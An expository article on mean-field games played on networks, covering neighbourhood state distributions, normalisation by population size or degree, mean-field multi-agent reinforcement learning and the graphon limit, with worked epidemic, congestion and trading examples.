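# Mean-field games on networks: neighbourhood averages, Markovian policies and the graphon limit

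## What is a mean-field game, and what changes when the agents sit on a network?

A mean-field game is a model of strategic behaviour in a very large population. Each agent pursues its own reward, which depends on the other agents only through the share of the population in each possible state. For example, a pedestrian crossing a crowded square cares how dense the crowd is in each place, but not who is standing there. A household deciding how much to save takes wages and interest rates as given, although its decision in principle moves them a little. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Guo and Laurière, 2026) uses both as motivating cases. To solve such a game, we predict how the population will be distributed, find the best policy for one agent given that prediction, and check that the predicted distribution results when every agent follows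 that policy.

The mean-field method works best when the agents are interchangeable. On a network they are not, because a disease or an opinion reaches each person through their own contacts. Research on mean-field games on networks examines how much of the method still works in this setting.

### The game with N agents

N agents play over the time steps 0, 1, …, T, where T is the horizon. At each step every agent is in some state s from a finite set S and picks an action a from a finite set A. The agent collects a reward r(s, a, μ) and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a, μ). Here μ is the empirical distribution, meaning the fraction of the N agents in each state at that moment. The initial states are independent draws from a common distribution μ₀. (Guo and Laurière also let rewards and transitions depend on the actions of the population and on the time.)

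The epidemic example has two states, susceptible and infected, and two actions, socialising and distancing. A susceptible agent who socialises becomes infected with probability w·μ(infected), where w is a constant between 0 and 1, while one who distances stays susceptible. Infected agents recover with a fixed probability. Distancing reduces an agent's reward by a fixed amount per step and being infected reduces it by 1, so each agent must weigh the penalty for distancing against the risk of infection, which depends on how the other agents have been acting.

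A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action at each step, and in the most general version of the game the rule may use the current states of all N agents. A policy profile is one policy for every agent. Write Jᵢ(π¹, …, πᴺ) for the total reward that agent i can expect under a given profile. The profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium if

Jᵢ(π¹, …, πⁱ, …, πᴺ) ≥ Jᵢ(π¹, …, π′, …, πᴺ) − ε

for every agent i and every alternative policy π′ that i might put in place of πⁱ. In words, nobody can gain more than ε by changing policy alone. With ε = 0 this is a Nash equilibrium.

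Guo and Laurière prove that the game with finitely many states and actions and a finite horizon has at least one Nash equilibrium. It may have several. For example, if two people each receive 1 for choosing the same fruit and 0 otherwise, both choosing apples is one equilibrium and both choosing bananas is another. An equilibrium can also leave every player worse off than another outcome would. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Guo and Laurière use, both prisoners confess and serve three years each, but they would have served one year each if both had stayed silent.

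Finding an equilibrium is much harder than knowing that one exists. The population has |S|ᴺ joint states, and a general policy must specify an action for each of them at every step. Ten agents with ten states each already have ten billion joint states. If symmetry means that only the number of agents in each state matters, ten agents have just 92,378 possible head counts, but a hundred agents have about four trillion. General policies also require every agent to observe all the others, which is why Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, looked for simpler strategies. Computing Nash equilibria is also hard in general, as shown by the complexity theory results that Laurière (2025) points to in *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games*.

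### The mean-field fixed point

A mean-field game tracks the fraction of agents in each state instead of tracking individuals. When N is large and the agents' random moves are independent, these fractions hardly fluctuate, and no single agent can shift them much. In the limit game, which has a continuum of agents, the fluctuations and the influence of any single agent vanish, so the population follows a deterministic path μ₀, μ₁, …, μ_T, called the population flow. An agent then needs to know only its own state and the time, since the distribution of everyone else is a fixed function of time. Cui and Koeppl (2021), in *Learning Graphon Mean Field Games and Approximate Nash Equilibria*, call a rule that uses only these two inputs a Markovian policy. Guo and Laurière call it decentralized, and use "Markovian" for rules that also depend on the joint state.

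An equilibrium of the limit game is a policy π together with a flow μ that satisfy two conditions. One is optimality: π must be a best response to μ. With the flow held fixed, a single agent faces an ordinary decision problem, and dynamic programming solves it backwards from the horizon,

Vₜ(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a, μₜ) + Σ P(s′ | s, a, μₜ) Vₜ₊₁(s′) ],

where Vₜ(s) is the best total reward still obtainable from state s at time t and the sum runs over the next states s′. The other condition is consistency: if everyone uses π, the population must actually follow μ. That calculation goes forwards,

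μₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ μₜ(s) πₜ(a | s) P(s′ | s, a, μₜ),

with the sum over all current states s and actions a. Each calculation needs the result of the other, so an equilibrium is a fixed point. Start from its flow, compute a best response, let the whole population use it, and the same flow comes back.

The following example is adapted from a congestion model of Guo and Laurière. Each agent chooses road A or road B and receives a reward of 1 on A or ½ on B, minus the fraction of the population on the same road. If the agents expect an even split, they expect a reward of ½ on A and 0 on B, so everyone takes A and the expectation is wrong. If they expect everyone to take A, they expect 0 on A and ½ on B, so everyone takes B and the expectation is wrong again. The only expectation that proves correct is that three quarters of the agents take A. Both roads then give a reward of ¼, so nobody has a reason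 to switch, and the policy "take A with probability ¾" produces this split.

If N agents follow the limit policy, each agent finds both roads slightly emptier than in the continuum, because only N − 1 others are using them, and the difference is larger on A. An agent who always takes A therefore gets a payoff 1/(8N) higher than the mixture gives. No other deviation does better, so the limit policy is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 1/(8N), which is 0.0125 for ten agents and 0.000125 for a thousand.

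Guo and Laurière prove a general version for games in which the transitions do not depend on the population and the rewards depend on it continuously. For any ε > 0, the limit policy is an ε-Nash equilibrium once N is large enough, as long as the deviating agent also uses a Markovian policy. General error bounds are looser than the one in the road example. *Networked Communication for Decentralised Agents in Mean-Field Games* (Benjamin and Abate, 2023) gives an error of order 1/√N for symmetric games with suitably smooth rewards and transitions.

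### Which assumption a graph breaks

Mean-field games rest on two assumptions, homogeneity and anonymity. Homogeneity means that all agents have the same transition probabilities and reward function. Anonymity means that an agent interacts with the others only through their overall distribution, so it would make no difference if two other agents swapped states. Laurière notes that under both assumptions one can expect an equilibrium in which every agent uses the same policy, which lets a single representative agent stand for the population.

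A graph is a set of vertices and a set of edges, where each edge joins two vertices. Here, each vertex holds one agent. The neighbours of agent i are the agents who share an edge with i, and the degree of i is the number of neighbours. For N agents, the adjacency matrix is the N × N table whose entry ξᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j share an edge and 0 otherwise, so the degree of i is the sum of row i.

Cui and Koeppl build their finite game on such a graph. The functions r and P are the same for all agents, but each agent responds to its own neighbourhood state distribution, which measures how much of its neighbourhood is in each state, instead of the overall distribution μ. By Laurière's classification, such a model keeps homogeneity and loses only anonymity. It would lose homogeneity too if agents at different vertices had different reward functions.

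In the road example, losing anonymity is enough to stop a single policy for everyone from being an equilibrium, even though all the agents want the same thing. Suppose an agent's payoff is reduced only by neighbours on its road, counted as a fraction of all N agents, and everyone still takes A with probability ¾. An agent linked to nearly everybody is still close to indifferent between the roads. An agent linked to half the population meets half the traffic, so its payoff is about ⅝ on A and ⅜ on B, and it should always take A. Head counts are also no longer enough to describe the population, because ten infected people in a city matter much more to someone who knows all ten than to someone who knows none of them. An exact solution therefore generally loses the saving from head counts and has to go back to the full list of joint states.

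### Other games "on networks"

The same phrase has two other common uses, and titles do not always make clear which one is meant.

In much of the literature, the graph is the space through which the agents move. *From infinity to one* (2011) takes a directed graph as the state space for a continuum of anonymous and identical players, and the population distribution is the share of players at each node. Guéant (2011), in *Existence and uniqueness result for mean field games with congestion effect*, allows the cost of moving from one node to another to depend on how crowded both are. In *A Class of Infinite Horizon Mean Field Games on Networks* (2018) and *First order Mean Field Games on networks* (2022), the edges are line segments, and the network they form is the players' state space. In Guo and Laurière's traffic model, a driver's state is the current road link and the time left before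 the driver can move on. Two drivers on the same link with the same waiting time are interchangeable however complex the road network is, so anonymity holds.

Benjamin and Abate use a network for communication during learning. Their agents play a symmetric and anonymous game, and they pass policies to one another so that more agents adopt the ones that seem to perform better. The links between agents can change from step to step, for example as robots move in and out of radio range. In their experiments, agents often learned considerably faster this way than when each learned alone. The links do not affect the rewards or the transitions, so removing them would change how the agents learn but leave the game and its equilibria the same.

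The graph determines who affects whom only when the agents themselves are its vertices, and only that case requires a new limit theory.

### Where the network versions came from

Economists were already studying dynamic games with a continuum of anonymous players in the 1980s. The present theory comes from two groups, both of which worked in continuous time with differential equations. Huang, Malhamé and Caines, who came from control engineering, combined a map from population flows to best responses with a map from strategies to the flows they generate, and looked for a fixed point of the combined map. They called this principle Nash certainty equivalence. Lasry and Lions (2007) introduced the name now used in *Mean field games*, by analogy with statistical mechanics, where a particle responds to the average effect of all the others. Guo and Laurière date the first treatment in discrete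 time and with discrete states to 2010.

As early as 2008, Huang, Caines and Malhamé questioned the uniform average in *A Locality Generalization of the NCE (Mean Field) Principle*. They observed that a person deciding about a vaccination might use the whole population's coverage as a rough guide to the risk of infection, but that close friends and colleagues matter far more than distant strangers. In their model, agent i gives each agent j a separate weight, and i's weights add up to 1. For the limit to work, the sum of the squares of an agent's weights has to go to zero as the population grows, uniformly over all agents. If an agent divides its attention equally among d neighbours, that sum is 1/d, so the condition requires every agent's number of neighbours to grow without bound. This is a strong assumption for a friendship network.

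The versions built on a general theory of graph limits date from about 2018 and 2019. They use graphons, functions that describe the edge density of a very large dense graph. Caines and Huang introduced graphon mean-field games in conference papers and gave the full proofs in *Graphon Mean Field Games and the GMFG Equations* (2020). Around the same time, Parise and Ozdaglar coined the term "graphon game" for static games. Cui and Koeppl later gave one of the first general formulations in discrete time, with algorithms for learning an equilibrium.

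Some games on networks can be analysed without the new theory. Delarue had studied a game on an Erdős–Rényi random graph, in which every pair of agents has the same chance of a link, and its limit is an ordinary mean-field game. Caines and Huang remark that the symmetry of this model leaves no agent in a distinctive position. A graph changes the limit game when it puts some agents in systematically different positions from others.

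### Groups as a halfway house

Multi-population games lie between a single homogeneous population and an arbitrary graph. The population splits into K homogeneous groups, each with its own state distribution. An agent in group k responds to all K distributions, for instance through a weighted sum in which the weight w_kl measures how strongly group l affects group k. An equilibrium consists of K policies and K flows, where each group's policy is optimal given all the flows and generates that group's own flow.

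Huang, Malhamé and Caines already had K classes of agents in 2006. Those classes differed in how their own states evolve, but each agent still reacted to the population as a whole, so the model relaxed homogeneity but kept anonymity. The 2008 paper removed anonymity by adding weights between groups. Laurière shows that the limit game can still be written as a classical mean-field game with a larger state space, by adding the group number to each agent's state as a component that never changes. For finite N this reduction is not exact, because independent random draws of the initial states will rarely put exactly the right number of agents in each group.

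In network terms, a multi-population game has a graph made of blocks, where every member of group k has the same connection to every member of group l. Each group is large, so by the law of large numbers its distribution is nearly deterministic. On an arbitrary graph, every agent may have a different set of neighbours. Each agent is then in effect a group of one, so any averaging must be over its neighbours.

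## How does the neighbourhood state distribution stand in for pairwise interactions?

N agents form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and on a graph every linked pair may interact. Cui and Koeppl replace all the interactions that involve agent i with one object, the neighbourhood state distribution of i at time t:

Gₜⁱ = (1/N) Σⱼ ξᵢⱼ δ[Xₜʲ].

Here Xₜʲ is the state of agent j at time t, and δ[x] is the Dirac measure at x, which puts a mass of 1 on state x and 0 on every other state. Only i's neighbours contribute to the sum, because the adjacency entry ξᵢⱼ is 0 for all other agents. The mass on state s, Gₜⁱ(s), is therefore the number of i's neighbours in state s divided by the total population size.

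Suppose N = 10 and agent i has four neighbours, two infected and two susceptible. Then Gⁱ(infected) = Gⁱ(susceptible) = 0.2. These masses sum to 0.4, which is i's degree divided by N. The neighbourhood state distribution is therefore usually not a probability distribution, so Cui and Koeppl call it unnormalised.

The measure Gₜⁱ replaces the population distribution μ in both the reward, r(s, a, Gₜⁱ), and the transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a, Gₜⁱ). In Cui and Koeppl's epidemic game, a susceptible agent who socialises becomes infected with probability 0.8·Gⁱ(infected), which is 0.16 in the example. Being infected lowers the reward by 2 per step and distancing lowers it by 0.5, regardless of the neighbours, so in this game the measure affects only the transition probabilities. In the limit game, an average over a continuum of labels replaces the sum over j.

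### Pairwise effects are the linear case

Suppose each neighbour j has an effect h(Xⁱ, Xʲ)/N on agent i that depends only on their two states, and that these effects add up. Grouping the neighbours by state gives

(1/N) Σⱼ ξᵢⱼ h(Xⁱ, Xʲ) = Σₛ h(Xⁱ, s) Gⁱ(s),

where the sum on the left runs over agents and the sum on the right over states. The right-hand side is linear in Gⁱ, because it only multiplies each mass by a number and adds the results. The converse also holds: any weighted sum Σₛ c(s) Gⁱ(s) splits into a contribution of c(Xʲ)/N from each neighbour. A sum of pairwise effects is thus the same thing as a linear function of the neighbourhood state distribution, and going from one to the other involves no approximation. The infection probability 0.8·Gⁱ(infected) is of this kind, since each infected neighbour adds 0.8/N to it.

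A threshold effect is not a sum of pairwise effects. For example, if an agent believes a rumour as soon as Gⁱ(believer) reaches 0.2, then in a population of ten, one believing neighbour has no effect and a second one changes the agent's mind. If the effects were pairwise, the second believer would add exactly as much as the first.

Neighbours' effects may not add up even when they act independently. Suppose each infected neighbour separately passes on the disease with probability 0.8/N. If N = 10 and two neighbours are infected, the agent escapes infection from both with probability 0.92², so the chance of infection is 0.154, slightly less than the 0.16 given by the linear rule. For large N, the chance is close to 1 − exp(−0.8·Gⁱ(infected)), which is nonlinear in the measure but still depends only on it.

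Cui and Koeppl's investment game has a non-linear reward. Each agent is a firm, its state x is the quality of its product on a scale from 0 to 9, and its profit per step is

0.3x / (1 + Σ x′ Gⁱ(x′)),

minus 2 if it invests in quality. The sum in the denominator is the total quality of the neighbouring products divided by N. With N = 10, a firm of quality 5 earns 1.5 if none of its neighbours has a product of any quality. One neighbour of quality 5 lowers this to 1, and a second lowers it to 0.75. The damage done by the second competitor depends on whether the first is there.

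Lacker and Soret (2022) write in *A Label-State Formulation of Stochastic Graphon Games and Approximate Equilibria* that earlier models of graphon games used pairwise sums. Their continuous-time model lets the rewards depend on the whole measure, linearly or not. It does not let neighbours affect how an agent's state moves, because that would have required a separate limit theory, which at the time covered only interactions through a single number. Cui and Koeppl allow general dependence in both the rewards and the state dynamics, but their main theorems require r and P to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that they change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in Gⁱ. A sharp threshold violates this condition, so the theorems apply only if a steep ramp replaces it.

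### What the measure leaves out

The measure does not record which neighbour is in which state. Four neighbours with two possible states each have 16 joint configurations but only five possible measures, one for each number of infected neighbours. With forty neighbours, there are about a trillion configurations but only 41 measures. This reduction loses no relevant information if the neighbours are interchangeable from i's point of view.

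Gⁱ also omits the links among the neighbours. Two infected friends who know each other give the same Gⁱ as two who have never met. Schmidt and Cui (2026) keep this information in *Mean-Field Control on Sparse Graphs*. They study a cooperative problem, in which all agents share one policy and maximise their average reward. Transitions and rewards in their model depend on the agent's neighbourhood as a graph, with a state attached to every vertex. They treat two neighbourhoods as identical if renaming the vertices turns one into the other. For an agent with four neighbours and two possible states, there are 90 such neighbourhoods but only five possible values of Gⁱ, and 28 of the 90 have two infected and two susceptible neighbours.

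In Cui and Koeppl's game, links among i's neighbours can affect i only indirectly. If j and k are neighbours of i and of each other, k's state enters Gʲ, changes j's chance of infection, and so reaches i through j a step later.

Several kinds of game do not fit this form. In a repeated dispute, an agent may want to retaliate against the particular neighbour who cheated, so it must be able to identify each neighbour and remember what they did. In a marriage market or a negotiation, each agent ends up with one partner, whose state matters far more than anyone else's. A trader may offer different terms to different neighbours, but an agent in the game above takes one action per step that applies to all of them. A person might join a protest only if two friends who know each other have both joined.

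Some of these limits have partial remedies. Cui and Koeppl note that an agent's state can include its type, so that "infected nurse" and "infected student" are separate states with different effects. This works for types that look the same to everybody, but not for relations such as being somebody's manager. Lacker and Soret replace the zeros and ones of the adjacency matrix with arbitrary non-negative weights, so a close friend can count for more than an acquaintance. But one neighbour would keep a noticeable effect in a large population only if its weight grew in proportion to N, and then averaging over many neighbours would no longer smooth out that neighbour's random moves.

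### Dividing by N or by the degree

Other models divide by the number of neighbours instead of the size of the population. Fabian, Cui and Koeppl (2024), in *Learning Mean Field Games on Sparse Graphs*, define the neighbourhood state distribution as

(1/dᵢ) Σⱼ ξᵢⱼ δ[Xₜʲ],

where dᵢ is the degree of i. The masses now add up to 1, so this normalised form is a probability distribution. In the example with four neighbours, two of them infected, the infected mass is 0.5 instead of 0.2. With the same infection rule, the chance of catching the disease rises from 0.16 to 0.4.

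Lacker and Soret obtain the normalised form from the 1/N formula by setting the matrix entries ξᵢⱼ to N/dᵢ for neighbours and 0 otherwise, a choice that comes from the random walk on the graph. The agent in the example then gives each neighbour a weight of 10/4 = 2.5, and two infected neighbours contribute 2 × 2.5/10 = 0.5. This matrix is not symmetric when two neighbours have different degrees, and its nonzero entries exceed 1 for any agent not connected to everyone. Lacker and Soret's theory allows both, whereas a graphon in the usual sense is symmetric and never exceeds 1.

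The choice between the unnormalised and normalised forms matters most for well-connected agents. If agent i has eight neighbours instead of four, and half of them are still infected, the unnormalised mass doubles to 0.4 while the normalised mass stays at 0.5. The unnormalised form suits an epidemic in which each extra contact adds a chance of infection. The normalised form is better for an agent who responds to the prevailing opinion among friends, or who has a fixed amount of time to divide among them.

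Normalising can remove the effect of the graph. In the road game of the previous section, agents with fewer links preferred road A because they met less traffic. If each agent measures traffic as a share of its own neighbours, every agent with many neighbours finds about three quarters of them on A and is indifferent again. The same holds in any game where the agents start from the same distribution and share the same rewards and transitions. If they all use the equilibrium policy of the ordinary mean-field game, every large neighbourhood has roughly the same mix as the population, and nobody in one has much reason to deviate. There may be other equilibria in which agents in different parts of the graph behave differently, but differences in degree alone do not force them. Agents with few neighbours are an exception, since their neighbourhoods remain random however large the population is.

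A third option is for graphs in which agents have many neighbours but are linked to only a tiny share of the population. On these graphs, dividing by N would make every agent's measure shrink to zero as the population grows, so Fabian, Cui and Koeppl (2022), in *Learning Sparse Graphon Mean Field Games*, divide by N·ρ, where ρ is of the same order as the share of all possible links that are present. The divisor is the same for every agent, so well-connected agents still have larger measures than others.

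The table compares the three forms in a population of 10,000 with an average degree of 100. Half of every agent's neighbours are infected, and ρ is 0.01.

| Divisor | Infected mass, agent with 100 neighbours | Infected mass, agent with 1,000 neighbours | Change when one more neighbour becomes infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| N·ρ | 0.5 | 5 | 0.01 |
| Own degree | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 or 0.001 |

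The total mass is no longer limited to 1, so the infected mass can be 5. An infection probability of 0.8 times that mass would be 4, so a model with this scaling needs a transition rule that levels off at or below 1.

### How much one agent can matter

The factor 1/N limits the effect that one agent can have on another. When a neighbour j goes from susceptible to infected, Gⁱ loses a mass of 1/N in the susceptible state, gains the same mass in the infected state, and is otherwise unchanged. If the reward changes by at most L for each unit of mass added or removed, then i's reward changes by at most 2L/N.

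Indirect effects are also of order 1/N over a fixed number of steps. Agent j may have nearly N neighbours, but it changes each one's next state with probability of order 1/N, so on average it changes the states of only a bounded number of them. Each of those changes then shifts Gⁱ by 1/N. The constants grow with the number of steps.

In the normalised form, one neighbour shifts the measure by 1/dᵢ, which is small only if i has many neighbours. In the ten-agent example, one more infected neighbour raises the chance of infection by 0.08 in the unnormalised form and by 0.2 in the normalised form. If the population grows to 10,000 while i keeps its four neighbours, the unnormalised increase drops to 0.00008, while the normalised increase stays at 0.2.

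The normalised and unnormalised forms can give very different results on a star graph, where one agent, the hub, is linked to all the others, who have no other links. Suppose the hub is infected, everyone else is susceptible, and nobody distances. In the normalised form, the hub makes up the whole neighbourhood of every other agent, so each of them becomes infected with probability 0.8, and about 80% of the population is infected in one step. In the unnormalised form, each becomes infected with probability 0.8/N, so the hub infects fewer than one person on average, however large the population is.

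The 1/N bound is thus a modelling assumption and does not follow from the graph. It is reasonable when people have very many brief contacts. It poorly describes someone who lives with one infected flatmate and sees nobody else, because it gives that person almost no risk of infection.

### Averaging the neighbours' actions

Similar averages appear in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where many agents learn by trial and error at the same time. The best-known version, from Yang, Luo and colleagues' *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), averages the neighbours' actions instead of their states. Each agent j learns a Q-function, which gives j's expected total discounted reward after a given combination of all agents' actions in a given state s. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents, N.

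To shorten the list, Yang and colleagues first assume that the Q-function is an average of pairwise terms, Q(s, aʲ, aᵏ), one for each neighbour k. They then replace each neighbour's action with the mean action ā. They write each action as a vector with a 1 in the position of the chosen action and 0 elsewhere, so ā lists the share of neighbours who chose each action.

A Taylor expansion justifies the second step. Each neighbour's action is aᵏ = ā + δᵏ, where δᵏ is its deviation from the mean, and each pairwise term is expanded around ā. The first-order terms cancel because the deviations add up to zero, leaving half the average of the second-order remainders. Yang and colleagues prove that each remainder lies between −2M and 2M, where M bounds how fast the gradient of Q can change, so the total error is at most M.

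This bound does not shrink as the number of neighbours grows. The remainders need not cancel, although Yang and colleagues argue that they tend to. Suppose the pairwise term is 1 for a neighbour who chooses "up" and 0 for one who chooses "down", and half the neighbours choose each. The true average is 0.5. If we extend the term to mixed actions by squaring the share of "up", its value at the mean action is 0.25. Every remainder is then positive, and the error is 0.25 regardless of the number of neighbours.

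With finitely many actions, however, we can avoid the error. Only the values at pure actions matter in the game, so we can extend the pairwise term linearly to mixtures. The remainders are then exactly zero, for the same reason that a sum of pairwise effects is linear in the neighbourhood state distribution. The main assumption is therefore that the interaction splits into pairs.

*Many-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (He, Doshi and Banerjee, 2021) gives an example of how that split can lead to a worse plan. Four employees form a ring, and each chooses between serving themselves, serving the group or balancing the two. Part of the reward depends on what all four do. If we compute this part separately for each linked pair, the best plan appears to have two or three employees serving the group and the rest serving themselves, for a total reward of 12. If we compute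 it from all four actions together, the best plan has one employee balancing, one serving themselves and two serving the group, for a total of 13. The paper proposes using the number of agents who choose each action, which loses no information when only those counts matter. For a fixed group of agents, the counts and the mean action contain the same information, so the loss in the ring comes from splitting the reward into pairs and not from averaging.

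Yang and colleagues tested their method on the Ising model from physics, with agents on a 20 × 20 grid who earn more when they point the same way as their nearest neighbours. The learned behaviour closely matched a standard simulation, but the reward in this model is a sum of pairwise effects, so the match is little evidence that the method works for other kinds of reward. In another experiment, up to 1,000 agents each chose a number from 0 to 9, and the reward depended on how close the total came to a target. With 500 and 1,000 agents, their methods learned this task and four other methods failed. This reward is not a sum over pairs, but it depends only on the total, which the mean action determines, and the neural networks can learn a non-linear function of that mean. The method can therefore succeed in practice even when the assumption that Yang and colleagues use to justify it does not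 hold. Their proof of convergence also needs a strong condition, that the equilibrium of every game met during training is either the best outcome for everyone or a saddle point, but they found that learning often worked without it. Later work such as *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still starts from the same split into pairs and the same mean action.

Cui and Koeppl object that Yang and colleagues use only averages of the neighbours, not distributions. With the vector coding, the average is the distribution of actions, so the objection applies only where a single number represents an action. More importantly, agents in the method of Yang and colleagues choose their actions after observing their neighbours' mean action, which remains random, while agents in Cui and Koeppl's game do not need to observe their neighbours.

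### States and actions together

A measure of states alone cannot distinguish an infected neighbour who stays at home from one who goes to a party. Amini, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Extended Graphon Mean-Field Games in Discrete Time*, include both the states and the actions of the neighbours. In their finite game, agent i responds to the aggregate

Zₜⁱ = (1/N) Σⱼ ζᵢⱼ φₜ(Xₜʲ, aₜʲ),

where ζᵢⱼ is a weight between 0 and 1, aₜʲ is the action of agent j, and φₜ is a function that turns a state and an action into a number. The aggregate enters both the reward and the transition probabilities, as Gₜⁱ did before. For the epidemic, let φ be 1 for an agent who is infected and socialising and 0 for everyone else. If one of the two infected neighbours in the ten-agent example stays at home, Z is 0.1, although the infected mass is still 0.2.

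Cui and Koeppl mentioned an extension to state-action distributions but left it out for simplicity. With finitely many actions, a modeller could also add each agent's last action to its state, but this enlarges the state space and introduces a delay of one step. Amini and colleagues avoid both drawbacks and allow actions from a continuous range, such as how fast to sell a share.

Their aggregate is also narrower than the neighbourhood state distribution because it is a single number. A reward may depend on it non-linearly, so thresholds and the investment game still fit. But a reward that depends separately on the numbers of infected and vaccinated neighbours would generally need two aggregates.

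Including actions also creates a loop within each time step, because the best action depends on the current aggregate, which depends on everyone's current actions. When only states matter, the aggregate is fixed before anyone acts. One of Amini and colleagues' uniqueness theorems limits this feedback by requiring the product of three quantities to be less than 1: how strongly φ responds to an action, how strongly the best action responds to the aggregate, and the overall size of the graphon.

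The main example is a group of traders who want to sell off their holdings. Here φ is the trading rate, so the traders affect one another only through their actions. When a trader's neighbours sell, the price falls and the trader's remaining shares lose value. In one version, a fifth of the traders form a hub. They are linked to everyone outside the hub, and the outside traders are linked only to them. If everybody sold one share per unit of time, a hub trader would face an aggregate of −0.8 and an outside trader one of −0.2. Hub traders also faced stronger selling pressure in the computed equilibrium. If the aggregate were instead divided by each trader's own degree, both groups would face −1 in the equal-selling case.

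## What replaces the graph when the number of agents goes to infinity?

An agent's neighbourhood state distribution is a sum over one row of the adjacency matrix. The matrix has no obvious limit, because it grows with every added agent. Graph limit theory therefore represents each adjacency matrix as a function on the unit square. Functions from graphs of different sizes can then approach a common limit, called a graphon.

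### From the adjacency matrix to the graphon

Take five agents, and link two different agents i and j whenever i + j is at most 5. The adjacency matrix is:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **2** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **4** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We divide the interval from 0 to 1 into five equal pieces and assign piece i to agent i. The step graphon W₅(α, β) equals the matrix entry ξᵢⱼ whenever α lies in piece i and β in piece j. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of randomly grown graph sequences*, draw such a function as a "pixel picture", with a black square for each 1 and a white square for each 0.

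Redrawing the graph as a step graphon keeps everything that matters to the agents because, as Lacker and Soret show, the neighbourhood state distribution is exactly an integral of the step graphon against the agents' states. Suppose agents 2 and 4 are infected. Agent 1's row is black from 0.2 to 0.8, and the infected labels in that range have a total length of 0.4. This equals two infected neighbours divided by five, since the factor 1/N is the width of one agent's piece.

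If we keep the rule i + j ≤ N and add more agents, the black squares form an ever finer staircase. *Very large graphs* (Lovász, 2009) gives the limit of these threshold graphs as W(α, β) = 1 if α + β ≤ 1 and 0 otherwise. The step graphon differs from this limit on an area of 0.18 for five agents and 0.01 for a hundred.

In general, a graphon is a symmetric, measurable function W on the unit square with values from 0 to 1. The step graphon of an ordinary graph takes only the values 0 and 1, but the limit can take values in between. Where black and white squares are finely mixed, the picture looks grey from a distance. The shade of grey at (α, β) is W(α, β), the density of links between agents with labels near α and agents with labels near β.

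### When are two graphs close?

The L¹ norm, which integrates the absolute difference between two functions over the square, works as a measure of distance for the staircase but fails for random graphs. Suppose a fair coin decides whether each pair of agents is linked. The natural limit is the constant ½, but every entry of the matrix is 0 or 1, so the L¹ distance is ½ for every N. Two independent coin-flip graphs also differ on roughly half of all pairs, and Lovász notes that renumbering the agents hardly reduces this, although the two graphs are alike in almost every other respect.

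The cut norm compares groups of agents instead of single pairs:

‖W‖□ = sup | ∫ over S × T of W(α, β) dα dβ |,

where the supremum runs over all sets S and T of labels. For two graphs with the same N vertices, the cut norm of the difference between their step graphons is the largest difference in the number of links between any two groups, divided by N². Lovász explains why the divisor is N² and not the number of pairs in the two groups: with the latter, the largest difference would always come from groups of one agent each, and the measure would be back to comparing single entries.

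The coin-flip graph does converge to ½ under the cut norm. *Convergent Sequences of Dense Graphs I* proves that a random graph on N vertices with independent links lies within 4/√N of its table of link probabilities, except with probability below 2⁻ᴺ. The number of links between two fixed groups is a sum of independent coin flips, and the chance that it differs from its mean by 3N√N or more is below exp(−9N/4). There are 4ᴺ ways to choose the two groups, so the chance that some pair has an error that large is below 2⁻ᴺ. Dividing by N² gives an error of 3/√N, and the missing links from agents to themselves add at most 1/N, so the total is at most 4/√N, or 0.04 for 10,000 agents.

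A step graphon can look uniformly grey without being close to a constant in the cut norm. Borgs and colleagues give the example of a chessboard, where every odd-numbered agent is linked to every even-numbered agent and there are no other links. With many agents, the step graphon looks as grey as that of a coin-flip graph. But if S and T both consist of the odd agents, there are no links between them, whereas the constant ½ would give a weight of ½ × ¼ = ⅛. The cut norm of the difference is thus ⅛, however fine the board. This matters in a game because, if exactly the even agents are infected, an odd agent has an infected mass of ½ in its neighbourhood and an even agent has 0, while the constant ½ would give both of them ¼.

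### Relabelling

If we number all the odd agents first and the even agents second, the fine chessboard turns into one with just four large squares. The graph is the same, but its step graphon is a different function, because step graphons depend on the numbering. The cut distance removes this dependence:

δ□(U, W) = inf ‖U − W^φ‖□, with W^φ(α, β) = W(φ(α), φ(β)).

Here φ runs over all rearrangements of the labels that preserve length. A sequence of graphs converges to W in cut distance exactly when the agents can be numbered so that the step graphons converge to W in cut norm. Cui and Koeppl assume the agents are already numbered this way. For a real network, someone would first have to estimate the graphon and assign the labels.

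Lovász also states that the space of graphons is compact in the cut distance, so every sequence of ever larger graphs has a subsequence that converges to some graphon. This is related to the multi-population games described earlier, whose graphs are made of blocks. *Convergent Sequences of Dense Graphs I* shows that any graph can be approximated by such blocks to within ε in cut norm using at most 4^(1/ε²) groups, regardless of N. For ε = 0.1 this is about 10⁶⁰ groups, too many for the general bound to be useful in practice. Smooth graphons need far fewer; for example, ten equal groups are enough to approximate W = 1 − αβ to within 0.1.

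### What the cut norm controls for the agents

A game theorist needs to know how wrong the limit is about each agent's neighbourhood. A second norm measures this directly. It treats the graphon as an operator, which takes a function g of the labels and returns its weighted average around each label:

‖W‖∞→₁ = sup ∫ | ∫ W(α, β) g(β) dβ | dα,

where the supremum runs over all functions g with values between −1 and 1. The subscript means that the operator takes bounded functions (L∞) to integrable ones (L¹).

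If W_N − W replaces W, where W_N is the step graphon of the actual graph, and g(β) is 1 when the agent at β is infected and 0 otherwise, the inner integral is the infected mass in the neighbourhood of the agent at α minus its value under the limit graphon. The outer integral averages the size of this error over all agents, and the supremum takes the worst possible pattern of infection. The bound therefore covers even patterns that arise from the graph itself, such as an outbreak among the best-connected agents.

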